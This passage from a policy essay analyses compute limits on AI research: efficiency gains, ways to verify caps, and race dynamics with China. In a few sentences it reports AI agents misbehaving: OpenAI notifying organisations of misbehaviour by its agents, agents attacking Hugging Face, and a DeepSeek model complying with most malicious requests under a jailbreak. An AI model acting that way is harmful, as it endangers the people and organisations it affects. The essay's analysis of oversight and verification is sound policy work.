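Ho objects that such models leave out how much past progress came from bigger training runs. If the best new methods help only at larger scale, a million AI researchers with fixed compute may find little of use. He thinks this makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. His colleague Phil Trammell suspects that dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining the results could slow them down. A shortage of training data could also be a bottleneck, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence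 explosion* (2026) concludes that it would slow the process without stopping it.

Forethought's model holds total compute constant, which is stricter than capping single training runs. If Forethought is right, freezing a leading company's compute at today's level might not prevent very fast progress. But the company in the model keeps all the chips it uses for experiments, so the results are much weaker evidence about a limit that took most of them away.

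### Research uses compute too

Researchers at AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI. They have to, because many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," as Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said. A ceiling on training runs could stop developers from testing which ideas work in large models. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that limits on compute would obstruct the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

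How much this would slow research is unclear. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, but they were guessing about conditions they had never worked in. Their estimate may also be less accurate for a world with millions of AI workers than for one with few researchers. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. When labour is plentiful, a lack of experiments is more likely to hold a company back, so limiting the compute for experiments should slow research more.

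Unlike a research compute cap, a ceiling on single runs doesn't restrict smaller experiments. A ban on certain research, such as the one in MIRI's draft, is meant to slow g directly, but Forethought doubts that this could work while compute kept growing. It says that if nobody had invented the Transformer, researchers would soon discover it, because even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Restricting research therefore makes more sense alongside a compute limit than in place of one.

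### Better methods also help the biggest developers

Compute still matters even if better algorithms erode compute limits. When a method cuts the compute needed for an existing model to a tenth, the developer with the most compute can use the same method to build something better than any existing model. If the method works best at large scale, that developer gains the most. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, but Ho still expects a tenfold gap in compute to be too large for the poorer companies to overcome at the frontier.

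This is a good defence of compute thresholds that trigger tests, but a poor one of a fixed ceiling. The most capable models will probably still use the most compute, so a regulator can find most of them by looking at the largest runs, and can adjust the threshold as methods change. But a developer that stays at Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP will build a more capable model every year, and may eventually build one the ceiling was meant to prevent.

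### Lowering the ceiling on a schedule

The obvious fix is to divide the ceiling by g every year, so that it falls as fast as the compute needed for the dangerous ability. If g is 10, a ceiling of 10^26 would fall to 10^25 after one year and 10^24 after two. Casper and colleagues recommend updating thresholds every three or six months, and a ceiling could follow the same schedule.

The regulator would need a good estimate of g. If it assumed 3 and the truth was 10, the ceiling after two years would be 11 times too high to keep the ability out of reach, while the opposite mistake would make the ceiling 11 times stricter than necessary. The regulator could avoid guessing years ahead by testing new models regularly and resetting the ceiling below the smallest training run that had come close to a dangerous ability. That would combine a compute limit with the capability tests that developers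 prefer, but it would work only if the tests caught the ability in time.

The ceiling also can't keep falling forever. If g is 10, it would fall from 10^26 to 10^22 operations in four years, and 16 H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Well before then, a rule that first applied to a few large companies would also cover universities and small firms. Lowering the ceiling on a schedule therefore works only for a limited time, which depends on g and on where the ceiling starts.

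### How much would a fixed ceiling slow things down?

Even a fixed compute ceiling would not be pointless, because it would stop one source of progress, the growth in compute. Compute for leading models grew about 4.5-fold a year until 2024, and each doubling of compute or efficiency adds roughly the same amount of capability. If g is 3, efficiency supplied about 42% of the combined pace, so a developer already at the ceiling would keep improving at 42% of its old speed. It would keep about 60% of that speed if g is 10, but only 23% at Patel and Han's figure of 1.57. Across these values of g, the ceiling would cut the speed of AI progress by between two-fifths and three-quarters.

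AI help with research changes this calculation more than any revision to the historical rates. If software used to supply half of all progress and now advances 2.8 times as fast, software alone now produces progress 1.4 times as fast as software and compute together did before. Even with METR's lower figure, software alone reaches 90% of the old combined pace. A company such as Anthropic could then stop enlarging its training runs and still improve its models about as fast as in 2024 and 2025, if its researchers kept their chips and smaller runs did not hold back new methods.

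The argument that better algorithms erode compute limits is therefore a good reason not to make a fixed cap on training compute the main safeguard against advanced AI, and it is getting stronger. It is a much weaker reason to reject a limit on research compute, which would slow both the search for better algorithms and the growth of training runs. A developer that supports export controls also can't use it to dismiss compute limits in general, because keeping chips from China makes sense only if better algorithms can't fully replace those chips.

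## Can limits on compute be verified?

A limit on research compute would not slow research if companies could secretly ignore it, and developers have doubted that outsiders could detect violations. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that a slowdown would be harder to police than an arms treaty, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and their inputs have many other uses. A developer that continued while the others stopped could take the lead, so each would be strongly tempted to cheat. Anthropic accepted that governments had created checks for other complex technologies, such as the inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but noted that those systems took decades to build.

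This argument applies to any slowdown, including the pause that Anthropic says it would join. The comparison with silos also conflates a building with its use. A silo has one purpose, so a satellite photograph gives inspectors most of what they need to know. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to photograph too, but the photograph doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

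In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators, who would have an employee's access to an AI company, "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with some by the end of November. Such evaluators can learn a great deal about what a company's known chips are doing, but they have no special way to find chips the company hasn't mentioned, and they can't enter a company in a country that refuses them entry.

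### Locating the chips

Checking a compute limit starts with a list of where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with such an agreement. They assumed that each government might spend billions of dollars trying to evade it.

The low-tech method needs no new inventions. Countries declare their data centres. Inspectors then visit, check that a random sample of the chips is present, and install cameras so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed. Arms-control treaties have used similar monitoring at the gates of weapons plants.

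Alternatively, servers in known places could check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state. One remedy is to seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small, secure processor, which could also monitor what the chip does.

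Scher and Thiergart gave these estimates of how long the main methods would take to develop:

| Method | What it would establish | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with inspections | Where declared chips are | Under a year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates and fences | Whether chips enter or leave | Under two years |
| Timed signals | Roughly where a chip is | Two to four years |
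| Secure processor sealed in a box with an existing chip | Where the chip is and what it does | One to two years, then about a year to produce and fit |
| Similar security built into new AI chips | Where the chip is and what it does | Three to five years |

The estimates date from November 2024, but they count development time from the start of work, so the two years since then do not by themselves mean anything is ready.

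New chips would be easier to track than existing ones, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips and inspectors could follow each one from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, though, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. A government that could demand sales records ought to do much better than researchers who rely on public records.

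### Learning what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know how the owner is using them. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of every job and inspectors confirm as many entries as they can. The operator then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

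Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors confirm 95% of them. At half the chips' top speed, the other 360,000 hours are enough for about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP. An operator that put these unconfirmed hours toward a single training run every month could pass MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than two months, and Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 in about 130 years. Inspectors therefore need nearly perfect accounts to enforce a low ceiling, but can tolerate quite a lot of error under a high one at a site of this size.

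Inspectors could confirm an entry by repeating part of the job in a data centre that both sides trust and checking whether the result matches. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order". It would have to handle the developer's code without leaking it, and they expect that a government in this position might guard AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

They are more hopeful about a method that requires no access to code. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, but a chip answering a customer in text sends out very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve text but would be nearly useless for training a large model together. Existing networking equipment would need only minor changes,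 and cameras could confirm that nobody had altered it. But the slow connections might also rule out legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication might work despite them.

Inspectors could also measure a chip's power use from outside and infer what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise its activity too easily for this to work alone. Measuring power becomes more useful if inspectors have already seen the code for a permitted job and recorded its power use, because they can then watch for departures from that pattern.

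Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared combine several of these methods. Two of the proposals come from teams that specialise in verification, one led by Mauricio Baker and the other by Ben Harack. Both teams want on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements on and around the chips, and the right to demand an inspection at short notice. Baker's team would also rerun declared jobs, while Harack's would restrict the connections between chips and require approval before training.

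If other methods fail, the operator can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is partly why Koopmanschap and Barten judge that known chips in monitored buildings are a solvable problem. The fallback is reliable but drastic, since it also stops all the permitted work.

### Hidden and scattered sites

Undeclared data centres are a harder problem, especially small ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. One researcher's satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that. At 1,000 chips the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if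 nobody is trying to hide them. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

Whether this matters depends again on the ceiling. Running at half speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days but would need more than six years to reach 10^27. The chips in the shipping container would reach 10^24 in about eight months. A government could probably enforce Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 with satellites and a few good informants, but to enforce MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 it would have to find sites that nobody knows how to find reliably. Supporters of ceilings have reason to set them low and keep lowering them as algorithms improve, but every reduction makes cheating easier to hide.

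Training is harder to detect when it is spread over many sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about 23 days. A single building holding all those chips would be among the most conspicuous in the country. Twenty buildings with 5,000 chips each could perform the same number of operations, and each would draw only about 5 megawatts. Inspectors would also have to consider many more data centres that had no part in the run. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

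Spreading a training run across several sites is inefficient because the sites have to exchange data over slower links. Developers have therefore preferred to train in a few very large data centres, but Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that a government would do the same. A state that wanted to break a treaty might accept a slower run in return for secrecy, and methods for training across distant sites keep improving. This means inspectors can't exempt a data centre just because it is too small for a forbidden run by itself. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track the chips first and search for secret data centres as a supplement.

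If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, only chips made before the agreement can be hidden, so the number to search for doesn't grow over time. People may also reveal a secret project. Only hundreds to thousands of experts know how to build leading AI models or the chips for them, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could start keeping track of these experts within a year. Rewards and protection for whistleblowers might expose a site that satellite images wouldn't reveal. Two of the eight proposals, Aguirre's and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no way to find hidden sites. This omission matters less in Aguirre's plan because his ceiling is so high.

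### Acting in time

Catching a violation is useful only if someone can stop the training run before it ends, since the owner of a finished model can copy it. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study. Koopmanschap and Barten cover ways to enforce an agreement but don't say how governments should respond to a violation they have found.

Inspectors at a declared site could have the power cut at a single point, but at a hidden site they would first have to convince their own government, which would then have to confront another government. That could easily take longer than the two days 10,000 H100s need to reach 10^24 FLOP.

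Slowing a violator down would give governments more time. Scher and Thiergart want checks that make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about 23 days; at a hundredth of that speed, it would take more than six years. They think weaker checks are still worth having, especially in combination.

### Checks within one country

Within one country, the government can require access to data centres and punish companies that lie, and employees can report violations to the authorities. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, argues that the United States could, with little preparation, require its developers to slow down. The easiest rule to check would be a full halt, with all compute used to serve customers. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, interviewing potential whistleblowers and giving them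 legal protection might be enough to enforce a rule on how companies divide their compute, but it would still prefer to have auditors inside the companies.

A research compute cap allows some research and forbids the rest, so it needs better records. The AI Futures Project wants companies to provide them in a verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular, externally audited report on how a company divides its compute. Larsen and Dean would have the company log the chip type, time and number of chip-hours for every job. For a research job, the company would also log the owner's name, the code and data, and links to any other jobs that job started. For customer work, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether any of that text is later used in training. It would keep the conversation itself unless the customer's contract forbids this.

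The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. It sorts the jobs partly with AI and partly by hand. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean admit they can't define this category precisely. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

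Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. If the company had mislabelled 10% of this compute, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be about 45%, though a company that kept cheating would face a new sample every two weeks. Sampling would not help if the descriptions were misleading, so auditors would need to see the code.

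An auditor has to establish that a company is using its visible chips as it says, and that it has no others. The second task requires records from outside the company, such as its contracts with cloud providers. Some of these records could have come from the customer checks that Anthropic asked California to drop from SB 1047.

Larsen and Dean don't think basic logging and auditing could verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% despite that incentive, but this is their own estimate, and no company has yet tried the system under a binding cap. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company capped at 15% for capabilities research might really use 21%. That is 40% over the cap, but only about a third of the 64% that an uncapped company uses in their example. Under a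 5% cap, the same error would let a company use more than twice its limit. The claimed accuracy is therefore good enough for a moderate cap but poor for a very strict one.

Embedded evaluators could do much of this auditing. Under Amodei's principles, which Lifland quotes and supports, they would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and verify that those practices "operate as described". Checking a compute cap would require access to the job records and people who can read them, a modest addition for evaluators who already have an employee's access.

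### Do other limits avoid the problem?

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that waiting periods are not much easier to verify than compute caps, because nearly every limit on inputs to AI research needs the same accounting of compute. A company can break almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. If Lifland is right, ease of verification is not a good reason for developers to prefer waiting periods.

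Enforcing a waiting period would require most of the information needed to check a research compute cap. An auditor has to check that the company isn't running its newest model in any of its research, which requires knowing what all the research chips are doing. Once the model is on sale, the auditor has to distinguish real customers from outside firms that use it for research and pass the results back to the company. The auditor must also confirm that the company has no hidden chips on which it could run the model.

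The cap does require a line between capabilities research and other work, which Larsen and Dean find hard to draw. But a waiting period also requires a line around the work that improves future models, because otherwise the company couldn't use its new model for anything. Hidden compute may even undermine a waiting period more than a cap. If a company hides 6% of its compute from a research cap, it gets 6% more research than the auditor knows about. If it uses that 6% to run a much better model than the rules allow, it could gain more than 6%, because the model might find improvements that the permitted ones would miss.

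Safety rules have the same problem when a company fails to meet them. If the penalty is a ban on further training, someone has to check that the company isn't training anywhere. A capability threshold also works only if the testers know about every model, including any the company trained on undeclared chips.

Lifland has medium confidence in his argument, and he works for the group that proposed the disclosures, so he has some stake in concluding that they are necessary. He applies the argument to "nearly all" limits, and there are exceptions. Anyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale, so a rule that only delays releases needs no disclosures. A delay to one very large training run is also easier to check than a cap, since the run occupies so many chips for so long. Lifland objects to relying on such delays because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime.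 The company could use them all at once when the delay ended, or a rival could steal them first.

The exceptions don't help Amodei much, because his proposed law would restrict what companies do with models internally, where customers can't see, and his waiting period depends on that restriction. So Lifland's argument seems right about the most important choice here, which is between a waiting period and a research compute cap. The difficulty of checking compute is a reason to doubt every serious limit on AI research, but it doesn't favour the waiting period over the cap.

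### Checks between hostile states

The doubt is much stronger between the United States and China, because a government that might expose a cheating company at home could help it hide from foreigners. Koopmanschap and Barten don't work out how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies. Technical devices also require trust, because a secure processor is no use to either government if that government suspects the other country's engineers have left a secret way to control it.

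AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is far more optimistic. It proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. Starting a secret training run would then be as hard as taking off from an airport without an air-traffic controller noticing. That is convincing for known data centres, but these simple inspections do less to find hidden ones.

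Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic than this but more optimistic than Anthropic. They say the vast majority of their methods need years of development. But they think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can make up for missing technology. They say this would require political will like that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide. If they are right, Anthropic's comparison with missile silos is a poor guide to the main obstacle, which is getting Washington and Beijing to let each other's inspectors into the buildings.

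Governments have barely begun to test whether limits on compute can be verified. Amodei's November essay welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline passes on only what a government chooses to report. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) look for claims about AI that the two countries could check. They find that methods of verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure vary in maturity. They think finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with officials and the industry.

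Amodei's proposed law covers companies that the American government can inspect, so it avoids the worst of these difficulties. They would arise in the last step of his September plan, an understanding with authoritarian governments. A waiting period would be no easier to check in a Chinese data centre than a compute cap. Lifland can't postpone such an agreement as easily. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so his plan probably depends on the kind of agreement that is hardest to verify.

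## Would limits hand the lead to rivals?

Verification can restrain only the companies and countries that have agreed to a limit. Others can keep going, so developers often argue that a careful company or country that slowed down would hand the lead to a careless one. Leading American companies worry about one another in this way, and the American government worries about China.

### Why both sides may race

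Suppose two sides, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell in the table gives A's result first and B's second, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty for racing would solve it, but promises don't, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

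The table assumes that each side most wants to race alone. A side that thinks a race could end with humans losing control of AI might prefer a joint slowdown. If the 3s and 4s are swapped, A wants to slow down when B slows down and race when B races, so its choice depends on how far it trusts B. A should then slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same, assuming the numbers measure how much A values each outcome. But if A rates falling behind at −7 instead of 1, it has to be more than 90% sure that B will slow down.

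In June, Anthropic offered to pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. That offer fits this second version, in which good checks may be enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees much more danger in falling behind. He said in September that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Someone with that view would want near-certainty about China before slowing down.

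Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the argument about companies. Precautions cost time and money, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leading companies paused now, those behind would catch up, and companies would choose riskier strategies. (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

The risk of losing the lead to rivals is a reasonable argument against one company stopping alone, but not against a law that binds every American developer, since a law could penalise racing. A company that fears its American rivals therefore has a reason to ask for a legal compute limit, though it may not get one. Anton Leicht says that Trump isn't interested and that Congress seems unlikely to act in time. He also thinks that the risk would stay almost as high if even one major developer refused to slow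 down (Leicht and Singer 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Amodei's version of the argument is about China, which American law does not bind. He wrote in September that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that those projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided those risks, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

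If an AI developer is six months ahead of an equally fast rival and slows to half speed, the rival gains half a month every month and catches up after 12 months. By then the leader has made six months of progress instead of 12, so it has delayed its own AI by six months, the length of its lead. At three-quarters speed it would stay ahead for 24 months, but the delay would still be six months.

The calculation changes if the rival depends on the leader. Suppose half of the rival's progress comes from copying. When the leader drops to half speed, the rival drops to three-quarters of its old speed, so it gains only a quarter of a month every month and takes 24 months to catch up. The leader has now delayed its AI by 12 months, twice its lead. In general, if L is the lead and c is the share of the rival's progress that comes from copying, the longest delay before the rival catches up is:

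L / (1 − c)

This somewhat overstates how long the leader stays ahead, because copying takes time. If the rival copies what the leader did six months earlier, it keeps its full speed for the first six months and catches up after 18 months instead of 24.

Chinese developers seem to copy a good deal from American companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says Chinese companies create thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. The AI Futures Project points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal.

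Nobody has a good estimate of c. But Anthropic lists copying among the main reasons that Chinese models have stayed close, and if Anthropic is right, Amodei's rule understates how much democracies can slow down. Stopping the copying would lower c but should also lengthen the lead, so it could raise or lower the formula's result.

### How long is the lead?

The American lead looks short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model, meaning one anyone can download. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Anthropic estimated in May that Chinese models in general were "at least several months" behind.

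These figures could be too high or too low. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Anthropic says Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models private too.

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. With a three-month lead, democracies that slowed down alone could get only three extra months if China copied nothing, or six if half of its progress came from copying. To get a year or two, they would need either China's cooperation or a much longer lead.

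Anthropic argues in *2028* that tighter export controls and action against distillation might secure a longer lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as the delay Amodei wants. But Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could convince China that it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Extending the lead to allow a slowdown could therefore make a conflict more likely.

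Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he says the country with the best model may not have the best robots or the most factories. Drones need minerals, energy, engineers and supply chains as well as software. He argues that an AI lead gives a military advantage only if it is large and lasting enough to defeat the other side's defences. A Chinese lead of a few weeks on benchmarks would be unlikely to do that, so Amodei's rule may be too strict about exactly when China draws level.

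### Nine times the chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack argues that the main American advantage is compute, not a research lead of a few months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this may let it do research about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' models are equally capable, after accounting for the limits of parallel work.

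The 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, which gives a rough way to check the effect of a research compute cap. Suppose the Chinese company has 100 units of compute and the American company has 350. Without a cap, both use 64% for capabilities research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example, so the Chinese company uses 64 units and the American company uses 224.

| Cap on the American company | Units it uses for research | Research speed compared with the Chinese company |
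|---|---|---|
| None | 224 | 1.9 times |
| 19% | 66.5 | About the same |
| 5% | 17.5 | About half |

Under the 19% cap in Larsen and Dean's example, the American company would do research about as fast as an uncapped Chinese rival and could keep most of its lead. Under a 5% cap, it would fall to about half the rival's speed and, assuming no copying, lose a six-month lead in about a year. A moderate cap therefore seems workable even if China refuses to join, but a very strict one does not seem workable for long.

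Fear of China is a much better reason to reject a ceiling on single training runs that only American companies observe than to reject a moderate research cap. Under such a ceiling, American companies could not use their extra chips to train a larger model, while a Chinese company with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could pass Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in less than eight months.

Under a research cap, chips not used for research can still do useful work, including for the military. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its compute into research, and American developers used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left to deploy. If the United States had 9 units of compute and China had 1, each would spend 0.5 on research, leaving 8.5 and 0.5. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies to defend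 against attacks.

Parrack also considers what happens if China pools its compute and the United States can't. By his ratio, all of China's chips come to about a tenth of the two countries' total, close to OpenAI's share of the world's compute. A single Chinese project with every chip in the country might therefore roughly match OpenAI, and the 3.5-fold advantage would disappear. Pooling would take chips away from everyone else in China, but a government that thought it was about to win might accept the disruption.

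Racing at maximum speed has drawbacks too. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Those delays are serious compared with a lead of about three months. He also argues that a slower pace would give companies time to protect their models from spies, which matters because the American lead is of little use if China can steal the best model overnight.

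Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds and asks only whether the United States can do it without losing its lead. He calls the analysis preliminary. If export controls failed and China bought or built many more chips, his answer would be much less reassuring.

Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion about milder rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimated that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, which would leave the advantage at about 9.8-fold. His estimate does not cover an outright pause, but he notes that most supporters of a pause want one only if China joins.

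### "The Chinese won't pause"

The Trump administration rejects a pause because it expects China to keep going. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said in September, according to Axios. A few days later, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering", which seemed to prove Bessent right.

But Amodei had not offered China an equal slowdown. The same essay asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Beijing had little reason to welcome these measures, so its response is poor evidence of how it would treat limits that bound both countries. Scott Singer thinks the response probably reflects geopolitics rather than a permanent position,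 and that it may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged the two governments to use their September talks, with Bessent leading the American side, to discuss loss of control and begin talking about how to moderate the speed of AI development. It did not expect the talks to produce a treaty.

Bessent's conclusion is too broad, even if China never agrees to pause. In that case, the United States can't stop indefinitely without losing its lead, but it can still slow down for a while. Amodei shares Bessent's fear of a Chinese lead, yet he wants American companies to slow down.

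The fear also rests on a belief that Chinese developers would be less careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for bypassing safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. These differences are serious, but they mostly concern misuse and don't show that Chinese models are more likely to escape human control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company.

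### A compute ceiling for China

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that wants strict limits on China's compute but proposes none on its own. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic wrote in *2028* that closing loopholes would "lower China's compute ceiling and correspondingly slow their AI advances", so it accepts that a compute ceiling can slow AI development. OpenAI and Google have joined Anthropic in condemning distillation by Chinese companies, but that does not commit them to a position on chips.

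Export controls appear to hold Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes him and a Tencent executive, who called the shortage of computing resources the most severe problem. But the controls have gaps. American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Anthropic, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. American rules did not cover such remote use until November 2026.

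Amodei told ChinaTalk, after DeepSeek's rise, that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because his worry was about the United States and China being equally matched. Anthropic develops this argument in *2028*, saying that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A long lead removes some of that pressure and, by Amodei's rule, gives democracies more time to slow down.

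On this reading, limits on China and a slowdown at home are parts of the same strategy. Anthropic also accepted some cost to itself in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra said no other leading developer had done so.

The same policies also suit Anthropic commercially. Chinese companies sell cheaper models, and *2028* warns that they could win customers around the world. It asks the American government to promote exports of American AI. Export controls may also leave more chips for American buyers. Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position would want to weaken its competitors whether or not it cared about safety.

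We would expect Anthropic to support export controls under either explanation, so its support isn't evidence for one over the other. How it uses a longer lead would be better evidence. The strategic argument works only if someone eventually gives up part of the lead to make AI safer. For example, a promise to accept a cap on research compute once the lead reached a year would work against the goal of a company that only wanted to win. No leading developer has made such a promise.

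Fear of China is also only one of Amodei's objections to stopping. In November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China stopped too. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so his view of alignment matters at least as much to his position as his view of China.

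### Should one company stop alone?

In November 2026, writers on AI safety argued about whether a company that takes the danger seriously should stop even if its rivals don't. Scott Alexander started the argument with the essay *Against SURA*, in which SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's description of the position Alexander opposes, which is that companies concerned about alignment must stop, their concerned employees should resign even if they work on alignment, and concerned countries should restrict AI, whatever anyone else does.

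Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore wants to protect the fallback, Plan C, in which companies that care about alignment race to widen their lead over those that don't. Shortly before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and use the lead to make one system safe, then release it just before the others catch up. If the careful companies stop now, they will have no lead to use later.

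That lead may be very small. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is following a similar plan but will probably have less than a month of lead to use. If so, and if Amodei's rule applies to companies as well as countries, Anthropic can slow down on its own by less than a month without losing its lead. That would leave room for its 14-day waiting period but not for the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. A lead that short would also leave Plan C little time for safety work.

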